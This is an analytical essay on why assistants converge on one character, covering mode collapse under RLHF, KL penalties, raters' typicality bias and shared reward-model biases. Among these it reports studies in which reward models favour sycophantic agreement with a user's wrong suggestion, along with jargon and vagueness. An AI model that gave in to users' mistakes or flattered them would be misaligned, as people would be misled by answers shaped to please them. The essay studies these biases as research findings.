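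Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, studied a simplified model that chooses between several equally good options and one bad one. They proved that training it with either REINFORCE or GRPO, without a KL penalty and with small enough steps, leaves it choosing a single good option with probability 1. REINFORCE samples an option and adjusts the model in proportion to the reward it earns, while GRPO samples a group of options and favours those that score above the group's average. Whichever good option training happens to sample becomes more likely to be sampled again, at the expense of the others.

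Dang and colleagues proved that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, it leaves the good options in their starting proportions. This matches the exact solution for equal rewards.

Collapse can happen even without chance. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the average course of training, which leaves out the luck of sampling. They found that the push an option receives equals its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the model's current average. Suppose two good options each have a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, while a bad option has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both good options have an advantage of 0.2. But the more common one gets a push of 0.10 and the other only 0.06, so the more common one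 pulls further ahead just because it started with a higher probability.

In one test by Sinha and colleagues, a model moved around a grid with several equally good regions. After training with GRPO, the model put most of its probability on one region, even though the set-up included an incentive for variety. When the researchers divided each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it, which cancels the advantage of outcomes that were already likely, the model covered all the good regions.

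Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even among options with equal rewards. This is too strong, because if every option has the same reward, every advantage is zero and, by their own equation, nothing pushes the model towards any one option. A head start matters only while the model still has lower-reward options to move away from. Once none remain, any further collapse would have to come from the drift that Dang and colleagues describe.

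These results support the premise that optimisation concentrates a model's responses, but they fit poorly with the claim that it leads every developer to the same character. If raters liked several personas equally well, a head start or luck would decide which one a model adopted. Base models that learned from similar text might give the same persona a head start, but luck would still vary between developers. Unless typicality bias breaks the tie, we should then expect each company's model to develop its own habits. Qiu and colleagues found roughly this pattern in how models open and close their replies.

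### Why a penalty may not be enough

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that any response the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero in the ideal trained model. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is very weak because that probability can be tiny. The comedian that supplies one response in 400 meets the condition, and so does a response that is $10^{43}$ times less likely than another.

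Huang, Xu and Li (2026) proved in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that, for any fixed penalty of the usual kind, a large enough gap between the best reward and the second best will put almost all of the probability on the best option. By the solution above, a persona that starts with half the probability needs a reward about 4.6β higher than every other persona's to reach 99 per cent. One that starts with only 1 per cent needs a lead of about 9.2β, which is less than one point at β = 0.1. Starting 50 times rarer only doubles the required lead because the lead depends on the logarithm of the starting odds.

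Some researchers instead blame the direction of the KL divergence, which the objective uses to measure the distance between distributions. The usual "reverse" KL averages over the trained model's responses, while "forward" KL averages over responses from the distribution the model is compared with. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, and Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that reverse KL makes a model concentrate on one cluster of good responses and neglect the rest.

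GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this is mainly a problem for models that are too simple to match their target. If you use reverse KL to fit a curve with one peak to data with two, the curve will tend to fit only one of them. But a language model is flexible enough to represent both, so the result depends on whether the ideal distribution has two peaks. They found that either direction of the KL penalty could lead to a varied or a narrow result, depending mostly on β, the rewards and the starting probabilities.

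Their account is more convincing for RLHF with a moderate penalty because it follows from the exact solution. Li and colleagues reach their conclusion by setting the incentive for variety to zero, because methods like GRPO don't include one explicitly. But a KL penalty towards the starting model already provides one, however weak. Li and colleagues' analysis fits best where β is very small, and there the two accounts predict much the same narrowing.

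This dispute matters for the selection explanation. If collapse comes from how particular methods search for a solution, better engineering might remove it at one company and not at another. If GX-Chen and colleagues are right, every developer who uses the objective with a small β is training towards a narrow model, and better engineering would only produce one more reliably. They also show that a developer can change this target. Their method raises the rewards of good responses that the starting model rarely gives, and it improved both quality and diversity in their tests.

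### From one prompt to one character

The calculations so far treat each prompt separately. The solution for a tax question doesn't depend on the rewards for a bedtime story, so the formula allows a different persona to dominate for each.

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to speak as a precise persona or a playful one. On tax questions, the precise persona earns a reward of 1.0 and the playful one earns 0.7. On bedtime stories, the rewards are reversed. At β = 0.1, the model would use the precise persona 95 per cent of the time on tax questions and the playful one 95 per cent of the time on bedtime stories. It would be highly predictable on each kind of request without having a single persona across both.

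A single character could emerge if training can't adjust the model's responses to each prompt separately. In the extreme case, training can only set one overall mixture of the two personas and can't change what either would say. If their responses don't overlap, each persona's new weight is proportional to $p(k)\exp(\bar{r}_k/\beta)$, where $\bar{r}_k$ is its average reward over all prompts. If nine requests in ten are about tax, the precise persona averages 0.97 and the playful one 0.73. The precise persona then gets 92 per cent of the weight on every request, even for bedtime stories, where raters prefer the playful one. A developer's choice of training prompts could therefore shape a model's character as much as its raters' tastes do.

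Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. They use the same parameters to answer every prompt, so rewarding a polite answer to one request may make their answers to other requests more polite. But they can also learn to adapt their manner to the request. Experiments are needed to measure how far a rewarded manner spreads.

The closest evidence in this literature concerns methods for solving maths problems. Huang and colleagues define a "strategy" as a group of responses that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. Among correct solutions from a Qwen model, they found that this link was much stronger between pairs using the same method than between pairs using different methods. They also proved that, under certain conditions on response length and training step size, common forms of reinforcement learning concentrate most of a model's probability on one strategy. Personas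 might behave similarly, so that rewarding one sarcastic answer strengthens sarcastic answers in general. But the study covered models rewarded for correct answers, not for a pleasing manner, and it defined each strategy within a single prompt.

Even for a single prompt, the formula doesn't show that training selects personas in particular, because it applies to any grouping of the responses. We could group them by length, by first letter or by whether they contain a list, and the groups with higher values of $\mathbb{E}[\exp(r/\beta)]$ would gain weight. A persona gains weight only if its manner affects its scores or accompanies something else that does. If raters cared only about correctness and every persona were equally accurate, the personas' weights wouldn't change.

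The equation also describes the best possible model, but developers may stop training long before they reach it. An assistant's starting weights may already have been lopsided after SFT. We therefore can't work out how concentrated an assistant is from β alone.

The mathematics can explain a character, and not just a set of favoured responses, only if training can strengthen a persona as a unit, as in the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. If Marks and colleagues are right, the weights $p(k)$ describe something real inside the model, and rewarding one answer could change which persona answers the next question. Otherwise, RLHF would still narrow what a model says, but the orderly assistant might be only a collection of separately rewarded habits.

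## Do raters prefer the typical, and would that favour a typical character?

The selection explanation needs something that breaks ties between equally liked personas in the same direction at every developer. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that typicality bias, raters' preference for typical text, breaks ties between equally liked responses, and that it would cause mode collapse even if a reward model captured raters' judgements perfectly.

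In psychology, the mere-exposure effect is people's tendency to like things more after encountering them often. Studies of processing fluency also suggest that text seems truer and better when it is easy to take in. A rater comparing two equally accurate answers about a tax form might therefore prefer the one that resembles other help pages. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features instead of evaluating responses carefully.

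This makes typicality bias plausible, but it doesn't show how strong the bias is when people rate AI responses. People also value surprise. For example, a joke is usually less funny the second time.

### How the bias would sharpen a model

Zhang and colleagues split the reward into three parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \epsilon(x)$$

The first part is how well the response does its task. The second measures how typical the response is by a base model's probability for it, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, and α is the strength of the bias. The third is noise that depends only on the prompt.

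The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The typicality part of that factor is $\exp((\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. It combines with the starting probability, while the noise cancels because it is the same for every response to a prompt:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

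Without bias, γ is 1 and equally good answers keep their starting proportions. If α is twice β, γ is 3. Two equally good answers with starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 then have weights of $0.6^3 = 0.216$ and $0.4^3 = 0.064$, which give probabilities of about 0.77 and 0.23. With the same γ, the 15-to-1 lead that training left unchanged in GX-Chen and colleagues' simulation would become 3,375 to 1.

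Typicality bias also limits what a small β can do. Without the bias, a rare response that raters like slightly more than a common one will always become the more likely of the two if β is small enough. With the bias, a response that starts out $R$ times rarer must exceed the common one in true reward by more than $(\alpha + \beta)\log R$. If α is 0.2 and the response is ten times rarer, the required lead is 0.69 points at β = 0.1, and it never falls below 0.46 however small β becomes.

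This links the selection explanation closely to the pretraining explanation, because raters would strengthen whatever base models already made likely. Developers with similar base models would then break ties in the same way without copying one another, but the resulting character would come partly from their pretraining text.

The formula also uses the same model to measure typicality and as the starting point for training. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models, but RLHF usually starts from a model that has gone through SFT. In that case, the typicality bonus multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by a power of the base model's. If SFT had made an unusual manner common, the bonus would pull the model away from that manner instead of reinforcing it.

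### Evidence from preference data

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They measured how likely each response was under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and tested whether the more likely response in each pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

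The more likely response did tend to get the higher rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM. These figures mean that in a typical case, a response that leads by one standard deviation of the differences in likelihood gets the higher rating about 59 per cent of the time. The estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.46 and 0.49, when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

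They also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often the preferred response was the more likely one. The ranges below cover five base models.

| Dataset | Source of the ratings | Likelier response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | Hybrid | 58.8–61.7% |

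All of these figures are above 50 per cent, but are weaker evidence than the HelpSteer result because they don't adjust for correctness. If better answers tend to be likelier, raters who cared only about quality would produce the same pattern. The UltraFeedback figures also come from a model's preferences, so they can't show that people have this bias. The effect was weakest for the summaries, which people rated. Zhang and colleagues describe the excess over chance as 4 to 12 percentage points, but their lowest result for the summaries was 1.6 points above chance, which is within the margin of error for 2,500 pairs.

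### The units of α

It is tempting to put α = 0.57 straight into the formula for γ, which would give 6.7 at β = 0.1. But the two use different units. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is the average multiplied by the number of tokens. For responses of equal length $T$, the correct exponent is therefore

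$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta T}$$

The table below shows how much this matters for 200-token responses. Each percentage is how often the model would give an answer that started with a probability of 0.6, if the only alternative was equally good.

| β | α used directly | α converted for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | γ = 6.7 (94%) | γ = 1.03 (60%) |
| 0.001 | γ = 571 (over 99.99%) | γ = 3.85 (83%) |

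The measured bias would barely affect a choice between two answers like these at β = 0.1, but it would sharpen the model considerably at the common setting of β = 0.001.

The bias could matter much more when one style is more predictable than another throughout. In the matched HelpSteer pairs, an average log-probability one standard deviation higher corresponded to about 0.35 more points of reward. At β = 0.1, that difference multiplies a response's weight relative to its rival's by about 33. So even a weak preference for predictable text could favour a style of stock phrases and standard headings over one in which every sentence is surprising.

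### Is it typicality that raters like?

The main weakness of the HelpSteer test is that Zhang and colleagues matched the responses only on correctness. They report no adjustment for length, coherence or style, so the estimate of α may partly reflect raters' preferences about any of these.

Length is a plausible confounder. The opening of a text is usually the hardest part to predict, so a longer response can have a higher average probability per token even if its style is no more conventional. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that length systematically affects people's preferences, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest length bias in human preference data. A modest bias could explain part of the HelpSteer result, but probably not all of it.

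Quality is harder to separate from typicality. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) used Zephyr, a small open model, to try to produce pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. Raising the randomness of the model's output made the stories less predictable but also introduced contradictions. Choosing pairs of ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability led to the same problem. In one of the less predictable stories, a clock was a neon display in one sentence and a metal ball in the next.

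The two researchers read eight of these pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. They had good reason to, since three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. The sample is tiny, and they had chosen four of the pairs as extreme cases. But it shows how a rater who only wanted a coherent story could appear to have a typicality bias. In the model of reward above, a preference for coherence belongs in $r_{\text{true}}$, not α.

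Nik Khah and Bahreini also ran a larger experiment in which language models judged 200 pairs of stories, with an adjustment for length. They tested 7-billion-parameter models from two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at every stage of training. When asked which story was better, the OLMo-2 models tended to favour the more predictable one and the Zephyr models slightly favoured the less predictable one, but most of these preferences were too small to distinguish from zero. Post-training hardly changed them. The researchers estimate that it could have increased the preference for predictable stories by at most about 5 percentage points, even for the pairs that differed most.

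We can't draw conclusions about human raters from that experiment. It matters for developers who get their preference data from models, because it gives no sign that a model develops a strong preference for predictable writing when it becomes an assistant. But the experiment used small models, and the much larger ones that developers use as raters may behave differently.

If raters reward typical text, preference training should move a model towards text that base models assign high probability to. In the same study, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this more directly by measuring how unpredictable each model's stories were under the other family's base model. For OLMo-2, unpredictability was 9.2 per cent below its starting level after SFT and 7.0 per cent below it after DPO. For Zephyr, the figures were 24.9 and 24.0 per cent. SFT, which trains models to imitate example responses, made the stories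 more predictable, and preference training with DPO then made them very slightly less so.

This is a problem for the claim that typicality bias is a major cause of mode collapse. A defender could say that the preference data for these two families contained little of the bias, or that ten story prompts are too few to detect its effect. Even so, other researchers have been quick to accept the claim. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) repeats it in a review of earlier work, and Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, list typicality bias as a root cause of mode collapse.

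### Suppressed responses

If typicality bias only sharpens a model's probabilities, less typical responses should still be recoverable. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover them with verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several responses and a probability for each. When they asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, it told the same joke every time, but when they asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it gave five different ones.

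They measured the effect on poems by Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The base model's diversity score was 45.4 per cent. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO, less than a quarter of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, the score after DPO was about 30 per cent, or 66.8 per cent of the base model's.

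Post-training had therefore suppressed much of the model's variety without erasing it. Two other studies found something similar. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models described the spread of people's survey answers more accurately than they reproduced it by answering the same question many times. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a model at a low randomness setting chose the same travel destination every time, but gave a wide range of destinations when asked for a whole distribution.

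It is less clear why verbalized sampling works. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to the stated probabilities, arguing that a request for a distribution leads the model to approximate what it learned in pretraining. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did no better overall than asking for all the answers at once. In one comparison on simple questions, GPT-4o gave 84.3 per cent of the possible answers within its first 50 when it also had to state probabilities, and 89.8 per cent when it didn't. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked Zephyr for stories it would give a probability below 10 per cent, and the stories were no less predictable than usual. The simplest explanation for the method's effect is that a model asked for a list avoids repeating itself.

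The recovery of variety also does not show that typicality bias caused the collapse. Any process that made other responses less likely without removing them, including the ordinary effect of a small β, would leave them available to a different prompt. About 70 per cent of Tulu's fall in diversity happened during SFT, before the model was trained on any preference data.

It would matter more for the selection explanation if other personas also survived in suppressed form, but greater variety in poems or jokes isn't evidence that they do. Ordinary requests led one model to write about an old bear ambling through the morning mist, while verbalized sampling led it to write about a bear who works as a tax accountant in Seattle. A single orderly and polite assistant could have written both.

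### From typical text to a typical persona

We can extend the mathematics from responses to personas in the same way as before. If several personas earn the same true reward and never give the same response, the new weight of persona $k$ is

$$p^*(k) \propto p(k)^{\gamma} \sum_y \pi_k(y|x)^{\gamma}$$

The first factor favours personas that were already common. The second favours personas whose responses are predictable, and its effect can easily be larger. For example, a warm tutor might supply 60 per cent of a model's responses to a prompt, divided equally between 100 possible answers, while an orderly expert supplies 40 per cent, divided equally between ten. At γ = 3, the expert would end up with about 97 per cent of the weight, even though the tutor was more common before. If both had ten possible answers, the tutor would end up with 77 per cent.

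So typicality bias may favour the most formulaic persona rather than the most familiar one. That fits the methodical side of the shared assistant character fairly well. But a greeting-card poet or a cheerful salesman can be just as formulaic as an orderly expert, so a preference for formulaic text would not favour the expert over either of them.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander tries to explain why two copies of Claude, left to talk to each other, tend to end up in rapturous discussion of spiritual bliss. He starts from the idea that a model simulates characters, so when a developer trains it to show one trait, it adopts the sort of character who would have that trait, along with that character's other traits. He suggests that Anthropic wanted Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that the nearest familiar character was "kind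 of a hippie". In a long conversation between two copies, a slight interest in spirituality could then build on itself.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to other traits. Claude has a male name, but if a user presses it about its gender, it says it feels more female than male. He attributes this to the stereotype of the helpful secretary as a woman. He calls this explanation "just a theory" and offers no experiment to test it. The explanation is close to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues.

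If Alexander is right, stereotypes could explain why rewarding some traits in an assistant also produces others that nobody specified. A developer who rewards careful and polite answers might also get headings and balanced conclusions, because the careful and polite writers in the pretraining text tended to use both. But the typical character would emerge from these associations in the base model even if raters had no preference for typical answers (α = 0), so the argument supports the pretraining explanation better than it supports typicality bias.

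The stereotype explanation also predicts that different requests lead to different characters. A developer who wanted a blunt and funny assistant would get a different stereotype, perhaps a talk-radio host, along with its other traits. Stereotypes can therefore explain why two developers who ask for the same traits get similar assistants, but not why they asked for the same traits.

The two mechanisms could still work together. Suppose 60 per cent of the kind and curious characters a base model can produce are therapists and 40 per cent are schoolteachers. Asking for kindness and curiosity would rule out most other characters, and typicality bias could then turn the therapists' modest lead into a large one. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the existing evidence for typicality bias has a large gap on this point.

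All of this evidence concerns the likelihood of text, which can differ from how typical a character is. When raters prefer the likelier of two responses from helpful assistants, they may be reacting to its wording, in which case we can't infer how they would choose between an assistant and a comedian. A comedian's reply could consist of very common phrases, and a conventional expert might write about an obscure subject in words to which a base model assigns low probability.

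What counts as typical also depends on context. After a question on a forum, the most typical text might be a short reply, a joke or a complaint that someone has asked this before. A courteous answer with headings and a balanced conclusion is typical of a help page or a textbook, and by now of an AI assistant. A base model's estimate of how likely such an answer is will therefore depend on what the surrounding text suggests about who is speaking. If its pretraining text included earlier assistants' answers, the model may assign a high probability to an assistant's manner because it learned that manner from them.

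The names in AI-written fiction illustrate the difficulty. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and found that a few names, such as Elara and Elias, kept recurring. They are far more common in models' stories than in human writing. Zhang and colleagues give three examples of a model's repetitive stories, and all three open with the disappearance of a woman named Elara. A preference for text like what people usually write would presumably favour names like Anna or John.

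Post-training data can explain this kind of habit without any preference for the typical. Hamilton and Mimno, cited by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, traced one model's stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. An assistant's manner could similarly have become standard among models while remaining unusual among people. Almost any habit will count as typical if we can choose the context after seeing the result. A defender of the typicality explanation might do this by replying that Elara is typical of the kind of fantasy story the model was writing.

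A proper test would compare personas directly. Researchers could write the same advice in several voices, such as an orderly expert, a gruff mechanic and a stand-up comedian, keeping length and accuracy equal. One group of people would rate how helpful each version was, and another would rate how familiar the character seemed. If typicality bias extends to personas, the more familiar characters should get higher helpfulness ratings, even those who are neither orderly nor polite.

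*PRISM-X* (2026) relates people's rankings of responses to the responses' length and to scores for four traits, which are more relevant to the argument than the likelihood of text. *Preference learning in shades of gray* found that the responses people preferred were slightly more positive in tone, though sentiment and politeness had only limited influence on their own. Raters could like a trait such as a pleasant tone regardless of how common pleasant characters are in ordinary text. The selection explanation might then hold without typicality bias, as long as raters at different companies like the same traits.

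## Do different developers' reward models reward the same things?

Developers usually train a model on a reward model's scores, not directly on raters' opinions. So even if raters everywhere liked the same traits, their agreement would lead to a single persona only if every developer's reward model rewarded those traits.

Two reward models can agree in three ways. They can rank the same responses alike, for example by both scoring a correct answer about a tax form above a wrong one. They can share errors, such as scoring a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one. And they can reward the same traits, for example by both scoring an expert's dry answer above an equally correct chatty one. The selection explanation requires agreement about traits, because if reward models agreed only about correctness, one developer's assistant could be dry and another's chatty. Shared errors could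 also produce a common manner, but raters might never have wanted it.

### Ranking the same responses

Reward models agree most when one response is clearly better. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 public models, of which 16 were dedicated reward models and 11 were models trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a score. Five of the reward models were studied in detail. Given a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt, these five scored the safe one higher in 84 to 92 per cent of 1,183 pairs, so any two of them must have made the same choice at least 68 per cent of the time, and probably more often. They also preferred stories in which someone follows a social norm to stories in which the person breaks it 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

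Training with any of these five reward models would push a model away from unsafe answers. That supports the selection explanation's claim about harmlessness, but we learn little about manner from it, since a joking assistant and a formal one could both refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

Character matters more when a request has no clearly best answer. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, then compared the average ratings with the scores of six top-ranked reward models. The scores matched people's ratings less closely among responses of similar quality and among those people disagreed about most. Jiang and colleagues conclude that current reward models tend to apply a single standard of quality and fail to score different but equally good answers equally.

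Part of this drop would occur with any imperfect measure. Among responses that people rated about equally, there is little variation to predict, so the correlation falls even if the reward model's errors are no larger. For the same reason, height predicts basketball skill less well among professional players than among the general public.

The result still matters because RLHF with a small β amplifies any difference in a reward model's scores, even between answers that people like equally. If different developers' reward models favor the same ones among such answers, training will make their assistants more alike, and if they favor different ones, it will make them less alike. Jiang and colleagues compared the reward models with people but not with one another, so their result is consistent with either possibility.

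### Errors in common

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for errors in reward models by changing one surface feature of a response at a time: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it. This produced pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people and four public reward models judged each pair.

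On average, the reward models tended to favour these features (a correlation of +0.36 between a feature's presence and the models' choices), while people slightly disliked them (−0.12). The models' choices differed from those of the majority of people on 39.4 per cent of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

Structure is an exception to these averages. The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5 per cent of the time, but people usually chose it too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. So the reward for structured answers reflects a real human preference, at least for short factual questions, while the reward for jargon and vagueness doesn't.

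The training data help to explain these errors. All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection of comparisons. In a sample of 2,500 of these, when only one response contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time. This is a weak pattern, and jargon may have accompanied better answers, but the reward models turned it into a much stronger preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the bias by training the reward models further on pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, while scores on a standard benchmark barely changed. Two developers' reward models could therefore score equally well on that benchmark even if only one of them rewarded jargon.

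Reward models agree about some kinds of formatting much more than others. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built pairs of responses that differed in only one feature, with 200 pairs per feature. The table below shows how often seven models preferred the version with the feature. An unbiased model would score about 50 per cent.

| Model | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Affirmative tone |
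|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 28.5% |
| Pairwise model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 47.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 59.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 85.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 21.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |

Six of the seven reward models strongly favoured bold text, and none had a preference against lists. But their preferences for emojis ranged from 15 to 97 per cent, and their preferences for an affirmative tone varied almost as much. This pattern is suggestive because it resembles Krishna and colleagues' trait test, in which assistants were consistent on structure but varied on playfulness. However, the seven models are not independent. Five are versions of Llama 3 or 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and OffsetBias is a retrained version of FsfairX.

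Some errors have persisted in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on a major benchmark, and found that all five penalised uncertainty. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. This fits the confidence assistants showed in the trait test, but it is evidence against the idea that reward makes them careful, if being careful includes admitting doubt.

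Reward models differed in whether they favoured long or short answers. On school maths problems, an older reward model from OpenAssistant was more likely to choose a correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was long. Several newer reward models were more likely to do so when it was short, probably because their developers overcorrected when selecting preference data to remove the older bias. Two developers can therefore start with the same human preference for long answers and end up with reward models biased in opposite directions.

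All five reward models also rewarded agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion. The reward models then scored the wrong answer higher between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Yet the assistants in the trait test avoided sycophancy. The two tests measure different things, because an assistant can avoid gushing praise and still give in to a user's mistake. Even so, the contrast suggests that developers may correct for some of what their reward models score highly. If they do, an assistant's character depends on its developers' intentions as well as on the reward.

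How much error reward models appear to share also depends on the test. In one of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's experiments, models chose between two continuations of a short passage, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred the continuations that fitted gender stereotypes, and none preferred those that contradicted them. But when two sentences differed only in the pronoun's gender, six reward models leaned towards the male version, four towards the female version and six towards neither.

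The DPO-trained models showed little preference either way on the gender stereotypes, possibly because their implied scores measure how far training has changed a model, which would cancel out any stereotype it started with. If so, the dedicated reward models' shared preference would come mainly from the language models that developers built them from.

### A preference for one model's writing

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour text that resembles a particular language model's writing. They used 4,800 responses from a dataset that contains the output of 24 models. For each of ten language models, they calculated how likely that model found each response compared with the other nine:

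$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y|x) - \underset{p \neq m}{\text{median}}\; s_p(y|x)$$

Here $s_m(y|x)$ is the log-probability that model $m$ gives to response $y$, divided by the response's length in bytes. A high $\Delta s_m$ means the response is unusually typical of model $m$, not just likely under every model. The table below shows the correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and reward for four of the ten language models.

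| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI (Llama) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork (Llama) | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.23 |

All five reward models gave their highest scores to text like Qwen2.5-7B's. This is some of the most direct evidence that reward models from different developers favour the same way of writing. Both Llama-based reward models preferred Qwen's writing to that of any Llama model, so they weren't simply favouring their own family. But the five reward models disagreed about several other models, and even similarity to Qwen2.5-7B's text accounts for only about 3 to 14 per cent of the variation in how they ranked responses.

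Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to give higher scores to styles that are common in their preference data. That can't fully explain the result for Qwen2.5-7B, because OpenAssistant released its reward model in 2023, a year before Qwen2.5 came out. Text like Qwen2.5-7B's may be better on average, or its developer may have optimised it for features that reward models already scored highly. The test can't separate the effect of style from that of quality, because the responses differed in both.

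### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model on preference data. Christian and others had ten leading reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The choice of base model accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in how much the reward models' rankings differed. One developer had used the same preference data to build two reward models, one from Google's Gemma and one from Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

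In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, using two groups of words from psychology. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "skills", while communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". They asked each model for the best or worst thing in the world in 54 slightly different ways. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

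On average, both groups still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama gave these words before the models were turned into reward models. It appeared in both the base and post-trained versions. In all 21 comparisons between Gemma and Llama models of various sizes, the Llama model leaned more towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model more towards "Love". The gap generally grew with model size.

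To see whether preference data could remove the difference, the researchers trained reward models from small versions of Gemma and Llama, using identical data and settings. The difference was largest at the start, shrank during roughly the first third of training on the Skywork data, and then stopped shrinking before it disappeared. The researchers also varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data left a smaller final difference, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. Results were similar with comparisons from a separate collection called Unified Feedback.

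A reward model built from Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and training on 100,000 comparisons didn't close the gap between it and the other two. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's biases too.

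These results give evidence both for and against the selection explanation. In its favour, the Gemma and Llama reward models became more similar as they learned from the same preferences. Gemma's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", and Llama's rose for communion words such as "families". Two different collections of preference data had similar effects, as we would expect if raters generally have similar tastes. Large developers could easily have more than 100,000 comparisons, so differences between base models might matter less for them.

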